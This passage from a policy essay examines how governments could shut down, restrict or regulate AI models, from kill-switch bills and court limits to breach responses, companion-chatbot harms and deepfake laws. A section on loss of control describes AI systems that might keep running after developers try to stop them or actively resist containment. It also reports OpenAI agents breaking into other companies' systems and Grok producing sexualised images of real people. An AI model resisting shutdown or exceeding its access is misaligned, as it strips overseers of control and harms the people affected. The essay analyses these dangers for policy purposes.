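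The bigger danger is that many users depend on the same model. If 300 water utilities used one model to run their pumps, an intruder with the right employee's password could stop all the pumps, with or without the bill. An attacker might also make a model misbehave just before a cyberattack, hoping that officials would switch off a tool the defenders needed. The bill would require CISA, when it writes the rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup or an earlier version of the model, but it sets no security requirements for the switch itself.

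Lieu's August article argued that kill switches are ordinary safety equipment in factories, subways and power grids, and noted that the owner of a stolen iPhone can erase it remotely. The article did not address hacking, and its iPhone example also helps his critics. In 2012, hackers got into the journalist Mat Honan's Apple account and used that feature to wipe his phone, tablet and laptop. Most people would probably still want the feature, along with a backup and a better password.

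### Blocking a release or blocking training

Other proposals would let the government act earlier. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 senators from both parties were drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models and let the developer challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not settled how much power the government should have.

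In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said the government should be able to stop or discourage companies from releasing models that could well cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing legislation that would also let the government block risky training and would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Lieu's bill is much more limited, and he has stressed that it would not slow down how companies build their models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

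A power to act during training would let the government intervene before anyone can steal, publish or misuse the finished model. It is also the only one of these powers that would reliably prevent harm from internal deployment, or stop an open-weight model before its developer publishes it. Lieu says his bill does not cover open-weight models.

Officials deciding whether to block a training run would have worse evidence, though, because they would have to predict what a half-trained model will be able to do from earlier versions and smaller models. They might never learn that a block was a mistake, because nobody would see the finished model. Enforcement would also need inspectors or reliable records inside the company, since customers can't see whether a training run has stopped, as they can when a product is withdrawn.

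*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. According to Axios, David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic could afford compliance more easily than a small competitor. But a power to block training would apply to Anthropic too, and a government block had already hurt the company in June.

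### Constitutional limits

A shutdown order may raise a First Amendment problem. Courts haven't settled whether a model's answers are protected speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Even if other judges agree, users can argue that they have a right to receive information. An order to stop a model from helping with attack code would be much easier to defend than an order to withdraw a model that millions of people also use for essays and political questions.

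The First Amendment also bars officials from punishing a company for its opinions. In a preliminary ruling in 2026, a federal judge found that the Pentagon had probably done this when it blacklisted Anthropic. Even a technically sound shutdown order could fail in court if the company showed that officials issued it to retaliate for its opinions.

Due process, the right to fair treatment when the government takes away property or liberty, does not always require a hearing first. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize spoiled poultry without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. But the government usually must reveal some of its evidence. President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it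 respond. Anthropic could have made a similar argument about the June order, which gave no details of the security concern.

The most serious obstacle may be that courts require clear authority from Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, judges refuse to read a vague law as giving the executive power over a matter of great economic and political importance. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, calls the doctrine central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision to strike down tariffs that President Trump imposed under IEEPA. Legion relied on the doctrine in its lawsuit over Fable. A judge might accept that an old law permits a three-day suspension of one model but not the licensing of every frontier model.

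The TikTok cases show how much a specific statute can help a restriction survive in court. After judges blocked the 2020 ban, Congress passed a law in 2024 that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 without a dissent. Congress had identified a particular danger, Chinese access to Americans' data, and had given the company 270 days to find a buyer. An AI emergency would not allow 270 days, so Congress would need to pass a law beforehand.

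### Broad powers or narrow ones

Broad emergency powers can cover a danger nobody predicted, whereas a law written for hacking might be useless against a model that helps someone make a pathogen. But a judge might block their use during a crisis, which makes them less dependable. They can also last far too long. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 is still in force, because presidents can renew an emergency every year and Congress generally needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto and end it.

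Rasser would give a new agency a narrow power instead. The agency would have 72 hours to check a serious claim and could then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency published an independently validated finding and a written decision within 30 days. Courts could review the result. A small jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring, while a more serious one might require limiting the number of users or keeping better records of what they do. Rasser answers the objection that nobody can evaluate a frontier model in 72 hours by saying that the agency would only need to check one specific claim against tests it had already done.

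The 72-hour check seems the most valuable part of this proposal, because a 30-day limit alone would not have shortened the June shutdown, which lasted less than three weeks. Rasser's plan also includes a mandatory 30-day review before release, which is close to the licensing that the June executive order disclaimed. Congress could adopt the emergency procedure without that review.

People who favour "radical optionality" want the government to build such powers now, along with the ability to test models and check claims, while leaving open whether it will ever use them. Nobody knows which danger will arrive first, and an unused law does much less harm than a month of improvisation. In an essay in June, Amodei described transparency laws, chip export controls and data on AI's labour effects as measures that "preserve optionality", but argued that they were no longer enough. Opponents of regulation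 worry that officials will be tempted to use a power simply because they have it. In 2026 the Commerce Department used the export control law to turn off a chatbot, although Congress had not debated chatbots when it passed the law in 2018.

That history is a good reason to write a new power narrowly, but not to wait. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said of Congress, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Several of the new powers were due to expire in 2005, but Congress kept extending them, and some lapsed only in 2020.

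## Containing a model and protecting what it threatens

Even when officials have clear legal authority, a shutdown order's effect depends on who has a copy of the model's weights. Anthropic could switch off Fable and Mythos in one evening in June because it controlled access to both. The same order would do less against a model that thousands of companies run on rented chips, and very little against one that anyone can download. In those cases the government also has to protect whatever the model threatens, which usually takes longer than a shutdown.

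### What a shutdown order achieves

| Where the model runs | Who can act | Effect of a shutdown | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its developer's servers | The developer | Ends outside use within hours | Answers and attack code that users already have |
| In a cloud provider's data centres | The cloud provider, sometimes with the developer | Ends use once the provider has found every copy | The same, plus the disruption to services that relied on the model |
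| On a thief's computers | The owner of the chips, or a foreign government if they are abroad | Stops one copy at a time | The theft, since nobody can prove that no other copy exists |
| Anywhere, after its developer published the weights | Download sites, cloud providers and chip owners, each on their own machines; a foreign government, for the next release | Makes the model harder to find and to run on a large scale | Publication |

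Changes a developer makes on its own servers don't affect material that has already left the company. If an attacker has obtained working code for a pump controller, the code will still run after the model goes offline. An order should also specify whether the developer's own staff must stop using the model, since cutting off customers doesn't end internal use.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models from their own data centres, and can stop a model there much as its developer could. But many cloud customers rent chips and run whatever model they like. The provider can cut off the chips in minutes, but it often doesn't know what is running on them, because customers expect privacy. Suppose a provider rents AI chips to 40,000 customers and 30 of them are running a dangerous model. It could question all 40,000, which would take days, or cut them all off, which would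 stop the attackers but also the software that reads a hospital's scans. The Commerce Department's November rule on renting out chips gives providers a reason to find out where their customers are based, but they can't tell from a customer's location which model it runs.

A developer can't switch off a stolen copy of its model, but it can tell officials what the thief took and what the model can do. Frontier models need a lot of computing power, so a criminal group would probably have to rent chips, which a cloud provider or a friendly government could cut off. A foreign intelligence service with its own data centre could ignore American orders, but it would have good reason to keep the weights to itself, so a theft may spread a model less widely than publication does. Switching off the developer's own version after a theft could make things worse, because defenders would lose the model while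 the thief kept it. Preventing theft is much more useful than responding to it. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington should not leave the security of frontier laboratories to the companies.

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*. An American website could take down its download page and cloud providers could refuse to run the model, but this would hinder a casual user more than an attacker who had already saved the file. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) says export controls can still help if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious chokepoint for large models, but some open models are small enough to run on a personal device,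 according to Hedlin (2026) in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

Hedlin also notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so the Chinese government is best placed to stop the next one. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that China has not decided how to balance the two.

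The permanence of open weights also has a benefit. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can't lose it overnight because of a letter from the Commerce Secretary. This gives people who worry about officials abusing a shutdown power a decent argument for keeping some good models beyond its reach.

A shutdown loses most of its value once other models can do the same things. An essay in Foreign Policy in Focus, *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), argues that this made the June restriction hard to sustain. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, measures how long a closed model's lead lasts in hacking. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a longer simulated attack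 on a company network, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

The gap may be wider for the newest abilities, because GLM-5.2 matched models released before Mythos. AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese open-weight model. It was still far behind the leading American models at hacking, but its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

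### When nobody controls the system

An AI system might also keep operating after its developer tries to stop it. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 defines loss of control as a situation where general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't meet this definition, because OpenAI could still stop its agents.

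Most of the planning for such an event is very recent. In 2025, researchers at the think tank RAND published proposals that emphasised readiness and coordination among the many organisations involved, and Apollo Research published a more specific playbook. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) builds on this work by matching types of incident to types of decision.

In an accidental loss of control, several systems might interact faster than people can follow. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for this, like the halts that stop trading when share prices collapse. Officials and companies would agree on the trigger beforehand, so the halt would not have to wait for a cabinet secretary's approval, and they would make it easy to reset. In an adversarial case, where the system works against attempts to stop it, people would have to authorise each step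 deliberately, moving to more drastic steps if earlier ones failed.

The most drastic steps would themselves do great damage. Gruetzemacher sorts measures into three classes by severity. The lowest class affects particular systems or facilities, and the middle class can disrupt a whole country's networks. In the highest class, officials would accept catastrophic damage to infrastructure to prevent something even worse.

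The authority to decide should follow the same order. A developer's on-call engineer should be able to stop the company's own agents, and a cloud provider should be able to suspend a customer. Only the president should be able to cut off communications or power for a whole region. If the system is running in another country, the decision belongs to that country's government, unless the United States is willing to violate its sovereignty.

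The proposal is untested, and officials may struggle to tell accidental and adversarial cases apart in the first few hours. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into other companies' systems without trying to escape human control. It would be safer to base the choice of who must approve a step on the number of bystanders it affects, because officials can estimate that number without knowing what the system is trying to do.

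Someone also has to decide when the emergency is over. Gruetzemacher warns against relaxing containment before responders have dealt with the threat, because the system could start again. That is sensible, but it could become an excuse to keep emergency measures in place indefinitely. An official other than the one who gave the order should have to approve each extension.

Gruetzemacher also expects officials to be more willing to order a drastic shutdown if they know that hospitals and food suppliers can cope with it. This is a good reason to prepare both, but also a reason to first settle the limits of the shutdown power, since preparation would make an unjustified shutdown easier to order too.

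### Repairing software before attackers find the flaws

Software is easier to protect than most targets because its maker can repair it. In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI at first limited their strongest hacking models to the government and trusted companies to give defenders time to prepare, according to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. During this period, Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used one of these models, Mythos, to patch their own products. Large banks were also among its first users.

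To use a model this way, a company has it read a program's code and flag possible flaws. An engineer checks which are real, then writes and tests a repair. The company sends out an update, and its customers install it. Mythos made finding flaws much faster, so the delays now come mostly from repairing them and installing the updates.

The amount of work is growing quickly. *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026* (Ullrich, 2026) reports that Microsoft's July update fixed 622 vulnerabilities, 62 of them critical. Another 427 were in Chromium, the open-source code on which Microsoft's Edge browser is built. Customers install the fixes as a bundle rather than one by one, but a bigger bundle has more ways to break something, so a cautious hospital will want to test it for longer.

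Attackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). In March the security firm Mandiant said that attackers exploited flaws an average of seven days before patches arrived.

The federal government can repair its own computers fairly quickly. On Tuesday 27 October 2026, civilian agencies had until that Thursday to fix flaws that could let hackers take over web servers without a password (DiMolfetta 2026, *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws*).

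Local utilities and small businesses are much slower to patch their systems. CSIS says they often lack money, urgency and technical expertise, and that old industrial control systems may need custom repairs. A water utility also can't stop its pumps whenever a patch arrives. Trump told CISA in Executive Order 14409 to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These tools would help a utility find flaws in its systems, but the utility would still need someone to fix them.

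### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The same order gave the Treasury 30 days to work with the AI industry and infrastructure operators to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. On 14 July the administration announced that the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, was running.

Suppose three companies use Mythos and find the same flaw in a free program that thousands of products contain. Without coordination, the volunteers who maintain the program get three differently worded reports. Under Gold Eagle, the companies send their reports to VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Software merges the duplicates and helps check whether the flaw is real. Engineers from government and industry then decide how urgent it is and work on a repair. In July, officials were still building a way to tell affected organisations about flaws without leaking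 them to attackers, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. They also planned to look for flaws themselves with closed models such as Mythos.

There is little public evidence of what Gold Eagle has achieved. The White House (2026) said it had begun to receive and prioritise vulnerabilities "at a speed and scale never seen before", but gave no figures. According to ExecutiveGov, CISA described Gold Eagle more modestly in August, as a tool to sort reports and supplement private efforts. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government should record a baseline now, "or nobody will ever know if this helped".

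Moussouris also warned that the Carnegie Mellon team has too few analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. That delay would make Gold Eagle worse than emailing the flawed software's maintainers. Gold Eagle also collects unpatched flaws in one place, which gives hackers a strong reason to break into it.

Some experts doubt that the country needs Gold Eagle. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the software security firm Corridor, said the private sector was already doing the work well. Stamos would rather restaff CISA, which Congress had assigned to warn people about flaws, than put the Treasury in charge. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security company Chainguard have started their own coordination projects.

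Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, doesn't expect people to report flaws to Gold Eagle first, but thinks it could be useful when a flaw needs national coordination. He also wants the government to tell people what to do about a flaw. Gold Eagle can probably help most with that advice, because intelligence agencies know which industries foreign hackers are targeting, which a volunteer programmer usually doesn't know.

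Companies may also hesitate to take part. A cybersecurity lawyer warned that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting its vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle (Pape, 2026, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*). A senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the 2015 law protecting companies that share cyber threat information. The law expires on 11 December unless Congress renews it, and banks, utilities and other industries have asked for an extension through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

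### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they said they had made the discoveries while testing unreleased models and had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

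Shutting down the models would not remove this danger. Once someone understands a mathematical weakness, they may be able to exploit it with ordinary software, without the model that found it.

A weak algorithm is also much harder to replace than a faulty line of code. Browsers, bank cards and satellites may all use it, and two computers can switch to a new algorithm only if both support it. In 2005, Chinese researchers described a theoretical attack on SHA-1, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Major browsers kept trusting website certificates that used SHA-1 until around 2017, when another team carried out a real attack.

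This time, replacements already exist. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024 to protect data from future quantum computers, and the companies say the new weaknesses don't affect those standards. Officials can therefore tell everyone to switch without revealing which algorithms are weak. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the change. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and affects algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027.

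A bank with 500 systems to convert doesn't know which to convert first. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, even though Bloomingbit, citing the Financial Times, reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

The NSA also reportedly asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* attributes this to The New York Times. In their statement, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

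A pause would leave fewer new attack methods to leak while the world is switching. But two companies found weaknesses separately, so others can probably find some too, and a pause at OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't stop a laboratory in China. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made a similar argument in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, favouring careful disclosure over slower research. Research can also reveal flaws in the replacements before everyone depends on them. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for the post-quantum standards, in about an hour on an ordinary computer.

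The NSA has the same conflict of interest as with software flaws, because it might want to keep a weakness for its own spying. Its public call for a faster switch is some evidence against that motive, since the switch would make the weakness less useful for spying. Delaying publication of the attack methods seems easier to justify than stopping the research.

### Why biological defences have to come first

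*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed that their models' biological expertise frequently exceeded that of human experts. An attacker would need more than expertise, so these disclosures don't prove that a model could help an amateur produce a weapon. But the government may not get a clearer general warning before an attack.

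Leicht and Phillips-Robins name several defences that the government may need to build ahead of time. One is synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check each order and the customer who placed it. A company can stop a dangerous order only if it is already screening when the order arrives. Screening also needs nearly every supplier to take part, which requires agreed standards and probably laws in several countries.

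Pathogen surveillance means testing samples from sources such as sewage or hospital patients for signs of an unusual disease. If cases double every five days, an outbreak found 30 days sooner is 64 times smaller when it is found. Laboratories need trained staff and months of ordinary results before they can recognise an abnormal one.

Stockpiles matter because factories can't supply everyone at once. Hospitals ran short of masks in early 2020 when the whole world was trying to buy them. Vaccines take even longer to supply than masks. Scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and the FDA authorised the first vaccine that December. Eleven months was a record for developing a vaccine, and it depended on years of earlier research into related viruses.

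Officials can build most of these defences without knowing which model or pathogen will cause trouble. The defences would also help in a natural epidemic, so much of the money would be well spent even if the threat from AI is exaggerated. And they don't require banning a model, which should appeal to people who fear overreaction. Leicht and Phillips-Robins accept that perfect protection from pathogens is nearly impossible, so safeguards on the models are still necessary.

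### Lead time needed and lead time likely

AISI found that open-weight models matched closed models' new hacking abilities about four to seven months after the closed models' release. This gap gives a rough idea of how much lead time defenders will have. AISI measured this gap only for hacking and warns against applying it to anything else, so the table's results for cryptography and biology are guesses. An asterisk marks an assumed time.

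| Threat | Defence | Time needed | Result with four to seven months' warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | A large software maker finds a flaw and sends out a repair | 1 month* | 3 to 6 months to spare |
| Software flaws | A small utility with one maintenance shutdown a year installs the repair | Up to 13 months* | Up to 6 to 9 months late |
| Weak cryptography | Anthropic and OpenAI switch by the end of June 2027 | Nearly 7 months | Between just in time and 3 months late |
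| Weak cryptography | Federal systems switch by 2035, the goal in a presidential memorandum of 2022 | About 9 years | More than 8 years late |
| Biological attack | The government builds surveillance and stockpiles | 2 years* | 17 to 20 months late |
| Biological attack | Companies develop a vaccine for an unknown pathogen | 11 months | Too late, because work starts only after someone identifies the pathogen |

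The real lead time could be much shorter. CSIS reports that, by most assessments, China either already has models with hacking abilities like those of Mythos or will have them in slightly less than a year. If someone steals a model's weights, the lead time may be zero.

For cryptography it could be longer, since a theoretical weakness can take years to become a practical attack, as it did with SHA-1. But spies may already be recording encrypted messages to read once an attack works, so messages that must stay secret until 2040 need the new standards now.

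Early access helps defenders, but its benefit is limited. If trusted partners got a model two months before its release, the small utility would still be as much as four to seven months late. A second maintenance shutdown each year would cut the utility's longest wait from 13 months to seven, saving six months instead of two.

Two months of early access would make little difference to a biological defence that takes two years to build. If the government had started building one in August 2025, after the four companies' disclosures, it would still have about eight months of work left in December 2026.

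## Acting on gradual harms

Gradual harm leaves officials time to investigate, hear objections and go to court, so they rarely need emergency powers. But most ordinary tools take between one and five years to change what a company does.

### Tools that need no emergency

The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs the benefits.

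Some chatbots on the companion app Character.AI present themselves as psychologists, therapists or doctors, according to *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026). An FTC lawyer could challenge that as deceptive with little more than screenshots. To challenge the emotional attachment such an app encourages, the lawyer would have to show that it injures people, and that injury is very hard to measure.

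The table gives a recent example of each main tool, timed from the first public step to the result.

| Tool | Example | Time | Where most of it went |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC study | Questions to nine social media and video companies, December 2020; report, September 2024 | 45 months | Getting documents from the companies and reading them |
| FTC rule | Ban on impersonating businesses and government: first notice, December 2021; in force, April 2024 | 28 months | Notices, comments and a hearing |
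| State attorneys general | Meta: investigation, November 2021; lawsuit, October 2023; proposed settlement, August 2026 | 57 months | Gathering evidence, then arguing in court |
| Private lawsuit | A mother's case against Character.AI: filed October 2024; agreement to settle, January 2026 | 15 months | Arguments over whether the case could proceed |
| State law | California's companion chatbot law: introduced January 2025; in force, January 2026 | 11 months | The legislative calendar |
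| Federal law | Take It Down Act: introduced June 2024; duty on platforms in force, May 2026 | 23 months | Votes in two Congresses, then a year for platforms to prepare |
| Purchasing condition | White House memo on agencies' use of AI, April 2025; deadline, April 2026 | 12 months | Agencies' reviews of their own systems |

The FTC's September 2025 inquiry into companion chatbots is a study, so it doesn't oblige anyone to change anything, and the agency doesn't seem to have published its findings yet. In summer 2026 the FTC also began investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, which could lead to enforcement, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). The FTC has confirmed the investigation but hasn't said which conduct it is examining, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over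 Consumer Risks* (2026).

Successful investigations usually end in a consent order, a settlement whose terms bind the company, often for 20 years. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, but each later breach of the order can bring a fine of more than $50,000. The FTC obtained a consent order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". It announced the settlement in September 2024 and made it final in February 2025, after a public comment period.

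The FTC can move much faster if it persuades a judge that a business is probably breaking the law. In October 2026 a federal court temporarily halted the activities of Digital Forensics, which the FTC (2026) accuses of misleading victims of sexual blackmail about what the company could do for them. This kind of fraud is much easier to prove than a chatbot's effect on someone's mental health.

The FTC has more difficulty making general rules than most agencies do. In 1978 it proposed limiting television advertisements for sugary food aimed at children. The Washington Post mocked it as a "national nanny", and Congress curbed its rulemaking powers, as Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts. On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI, which is quicker to issue than a rule. Under the proposal, developers probably deceive customers if they steer a model's answers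 towards aims that users don't expect, unless they clearly disclose it. Techdirt objects that the FTC identified no deceived customer, and that the First Amendment protects these choices as editing. Read literally, the proposal could also cover a chatbot that quietly steers a distressed teenager towards help. Consumer-protection law is broad enough to cover new harms, but an administration can also use that breadth to promote its own idea of accuracy.

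The government can set purchasing conditions without a new law. The April 2025 memo required agencies to apply minimum safeguards, such as testing and human oversight, to AI used in important decisions about people, or stop using it. A benefits agency could also write a maximum error rate into its contract. But states run many benefit programmes, and the federal government doesn't buy companion apps for teenagers. President Trump's February 2026 instruction to stop using Anthropic's models shows that a purchasing decision can also hurt a company that officials dislike.

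### Companion chatbots and minors

The public learned of the first deaths long after they happened. A 13-year-old girl in Colorado who had confided in a Character.AI chatbot died by suicide in November 2023, but her family did not sue until September 2025. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October and included some of his conversations with its chatbot in her complaint. The complaint gave only one side's account, but the conversations were the first detailed public evidence, and several states began investigating.

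| Date | Event | Months since Garcia sued |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | 0 |
| 11 September 2025 | The FTC sends questions to seven companies | 11 |
| 5 November 2025 | New York's companion chatbot law takes effect | 12 |
| 25 November 2025 | Character.AI's deadline for ending open-ended chats for under-18s | 13 |
| 1 January 2026 | California's law, Senate Bill 243, takes effect | 14 |
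| 12 October 2026 | Character.AI announces its bankruptcy | 24 |

The first binding change therefore came about a year after Garcia sued and 20 months after her son died. New York requires companies to watch for signs of suicidal thoughts, refer those users to crisis services, and remind users that they are talking to a machine. California has similar duties, adds reminders for minors to take a break, and lets injured users sue. Mills (2026) points out in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that this right means families don't have to wait for a regulator. Mills also counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases, which gave the families some redress but left open whether the chatbots caused the deaths.

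Neither law keeps minors off companion apps. Character.AI made that much bigger change voluntarily, and announced it in October 2025, a day after two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. But a company can abandon a voluntary change, and the Illinois attorney general's office warned that a buyer of the company could reverse this one. Voluntary safeguards can also work badly. Klein (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* that researchers testing ChatGPT's protections for teenagers found that it did not promptly alert parents to unsafe conversations.

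Character.AI's bankruptcy complicated enforcement. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it said it would close the platform if it couldn't find a buyer. Bankruptcy pauses most private lawsuits, and a buyer may not inherit the seller's obligations.

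Forty attorneys general asked for nine conditions to protect user data in any sale of Character.AI, but the draft contract included none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). On 24 November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale, objecting that it would transfer the private chats of more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to minors (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*).

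On 2 December the company named a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which bid more than $32 million and plans to keep the platform running. Under the terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will not receive minors' accounts or data. This is a gain for the states, but it won't protect the chats of children who gave a false age when they signed up. The announcement doesn't specify whether the buyer may admit minors again. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

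The states are now pursuing a larger company, OpenAI. Eight attorneys general sued it separately on 14 October, and many of their claims resemble those against Meta (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Meta's case suggests that such lawsuits can achieve a lot but take years. Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and make major changes to Instagram and Facebook within months, subject to court approval (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion (AEI, *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*, 2026). The settlement came 34 months after the lawsuit. At that pace, the OpenAI cases would end in August 2029, when a child who had just turned 13 when they were filed would be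 nearly 16.

### Sexual images made with AI

Congress took much longer to act on fake sexual images, even though hardly anyone doubted the harm. In October 2019 the security firm Deeptrace reported finding about 14,700 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornography made without the subject's consent.

| Date | Event | Months since Deeptrace's count |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Deeptrace publishes its count | 0 |
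| October 2023 | Girls at schools in New Jersey and Texas learn that classmates have made fake nude images of them | 48 |
| June 2024 | Senators introduce the Take It Down Act | 56 |
| May 2025 | President Trump signs it, making publication of such images a federal crime | 67 |
| January 2026 | Production of sexualised images by the chatbot Grok peaks | 75 |
| May 2026 | Platforms must remove reported images within 48 hours | 79 |

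Imposing a national duty on platforms took more than six and a half years. Four of those years passed before the school cases gave Congress victims whom voters could easily picture. Lawsuits against small websites were quicker. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 sites that make fake nudes, and by June 2025 had a settlement with a court order against one company.

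The Grok scandal came during the year Congress had given platforms to prepare. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, at first joined in by asking it for a picture of himself in a bikini, which he called "perfect". After reports that Grok was doing the same to pictures of children, Musk said that people who used it that way would "suffer consequences", according to Techdirt.

On 9 January 2026, Musk's social network X limited Grok's image tool on the platform to paying customers. Days later it said it would stop Grok from editing images to put real people in revealing clothes. Bad publicity, bans in Indonesia and Malaysia, and an investigation in California had brought about these changes within weeks, though federal law did not yet require them. But Reuters reporters found in February that Grok still made some images of this kind.

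The Act would have helped only a little even if the removal duty had already applied. A platform has to remove an image after a victim complains, but the duty doesn't stop anyone from generating another. At its peak, Grok made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. At that rate, it could have made more than 320,000 in the 48 hours a platform has to remove one. Many of Grok's images were probably bikini pictures, which generally fall outside the Act's definition of an intimate image.

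In May 2026 the FTC, which enforces the removal duty, sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) for victims whose images were not removed by the deadline. Police have also arrested several people for using Grok to make sexual images of children, in some cases after reports from X. xAI has sued one user and faces several lawsuits itself.

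Minnesota has gone further and banned the technology that makes fake nudes. In July, xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it violates the First Amendment. Techdirt, which has no sympathy for Musk or such apps, thinks xAI is probably right because the law is far too broad. If the court agrees, Minnesota will have to write a narrower law.

### Job loss and automatic triggers

No federal agency has a mandate to stop a company from replacing workers with AI. Employers with at least 100 workers generally have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but they don't need permission. The government therefore responds mainly by reducing the damage after the initial harm, which Bernardi and colleagues call a remedial intervention. For lost jobs, this mostly means giving workers money and training. Bernardi and colleagues note that enough compensation could leave displaced workers better off, at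 least financially.

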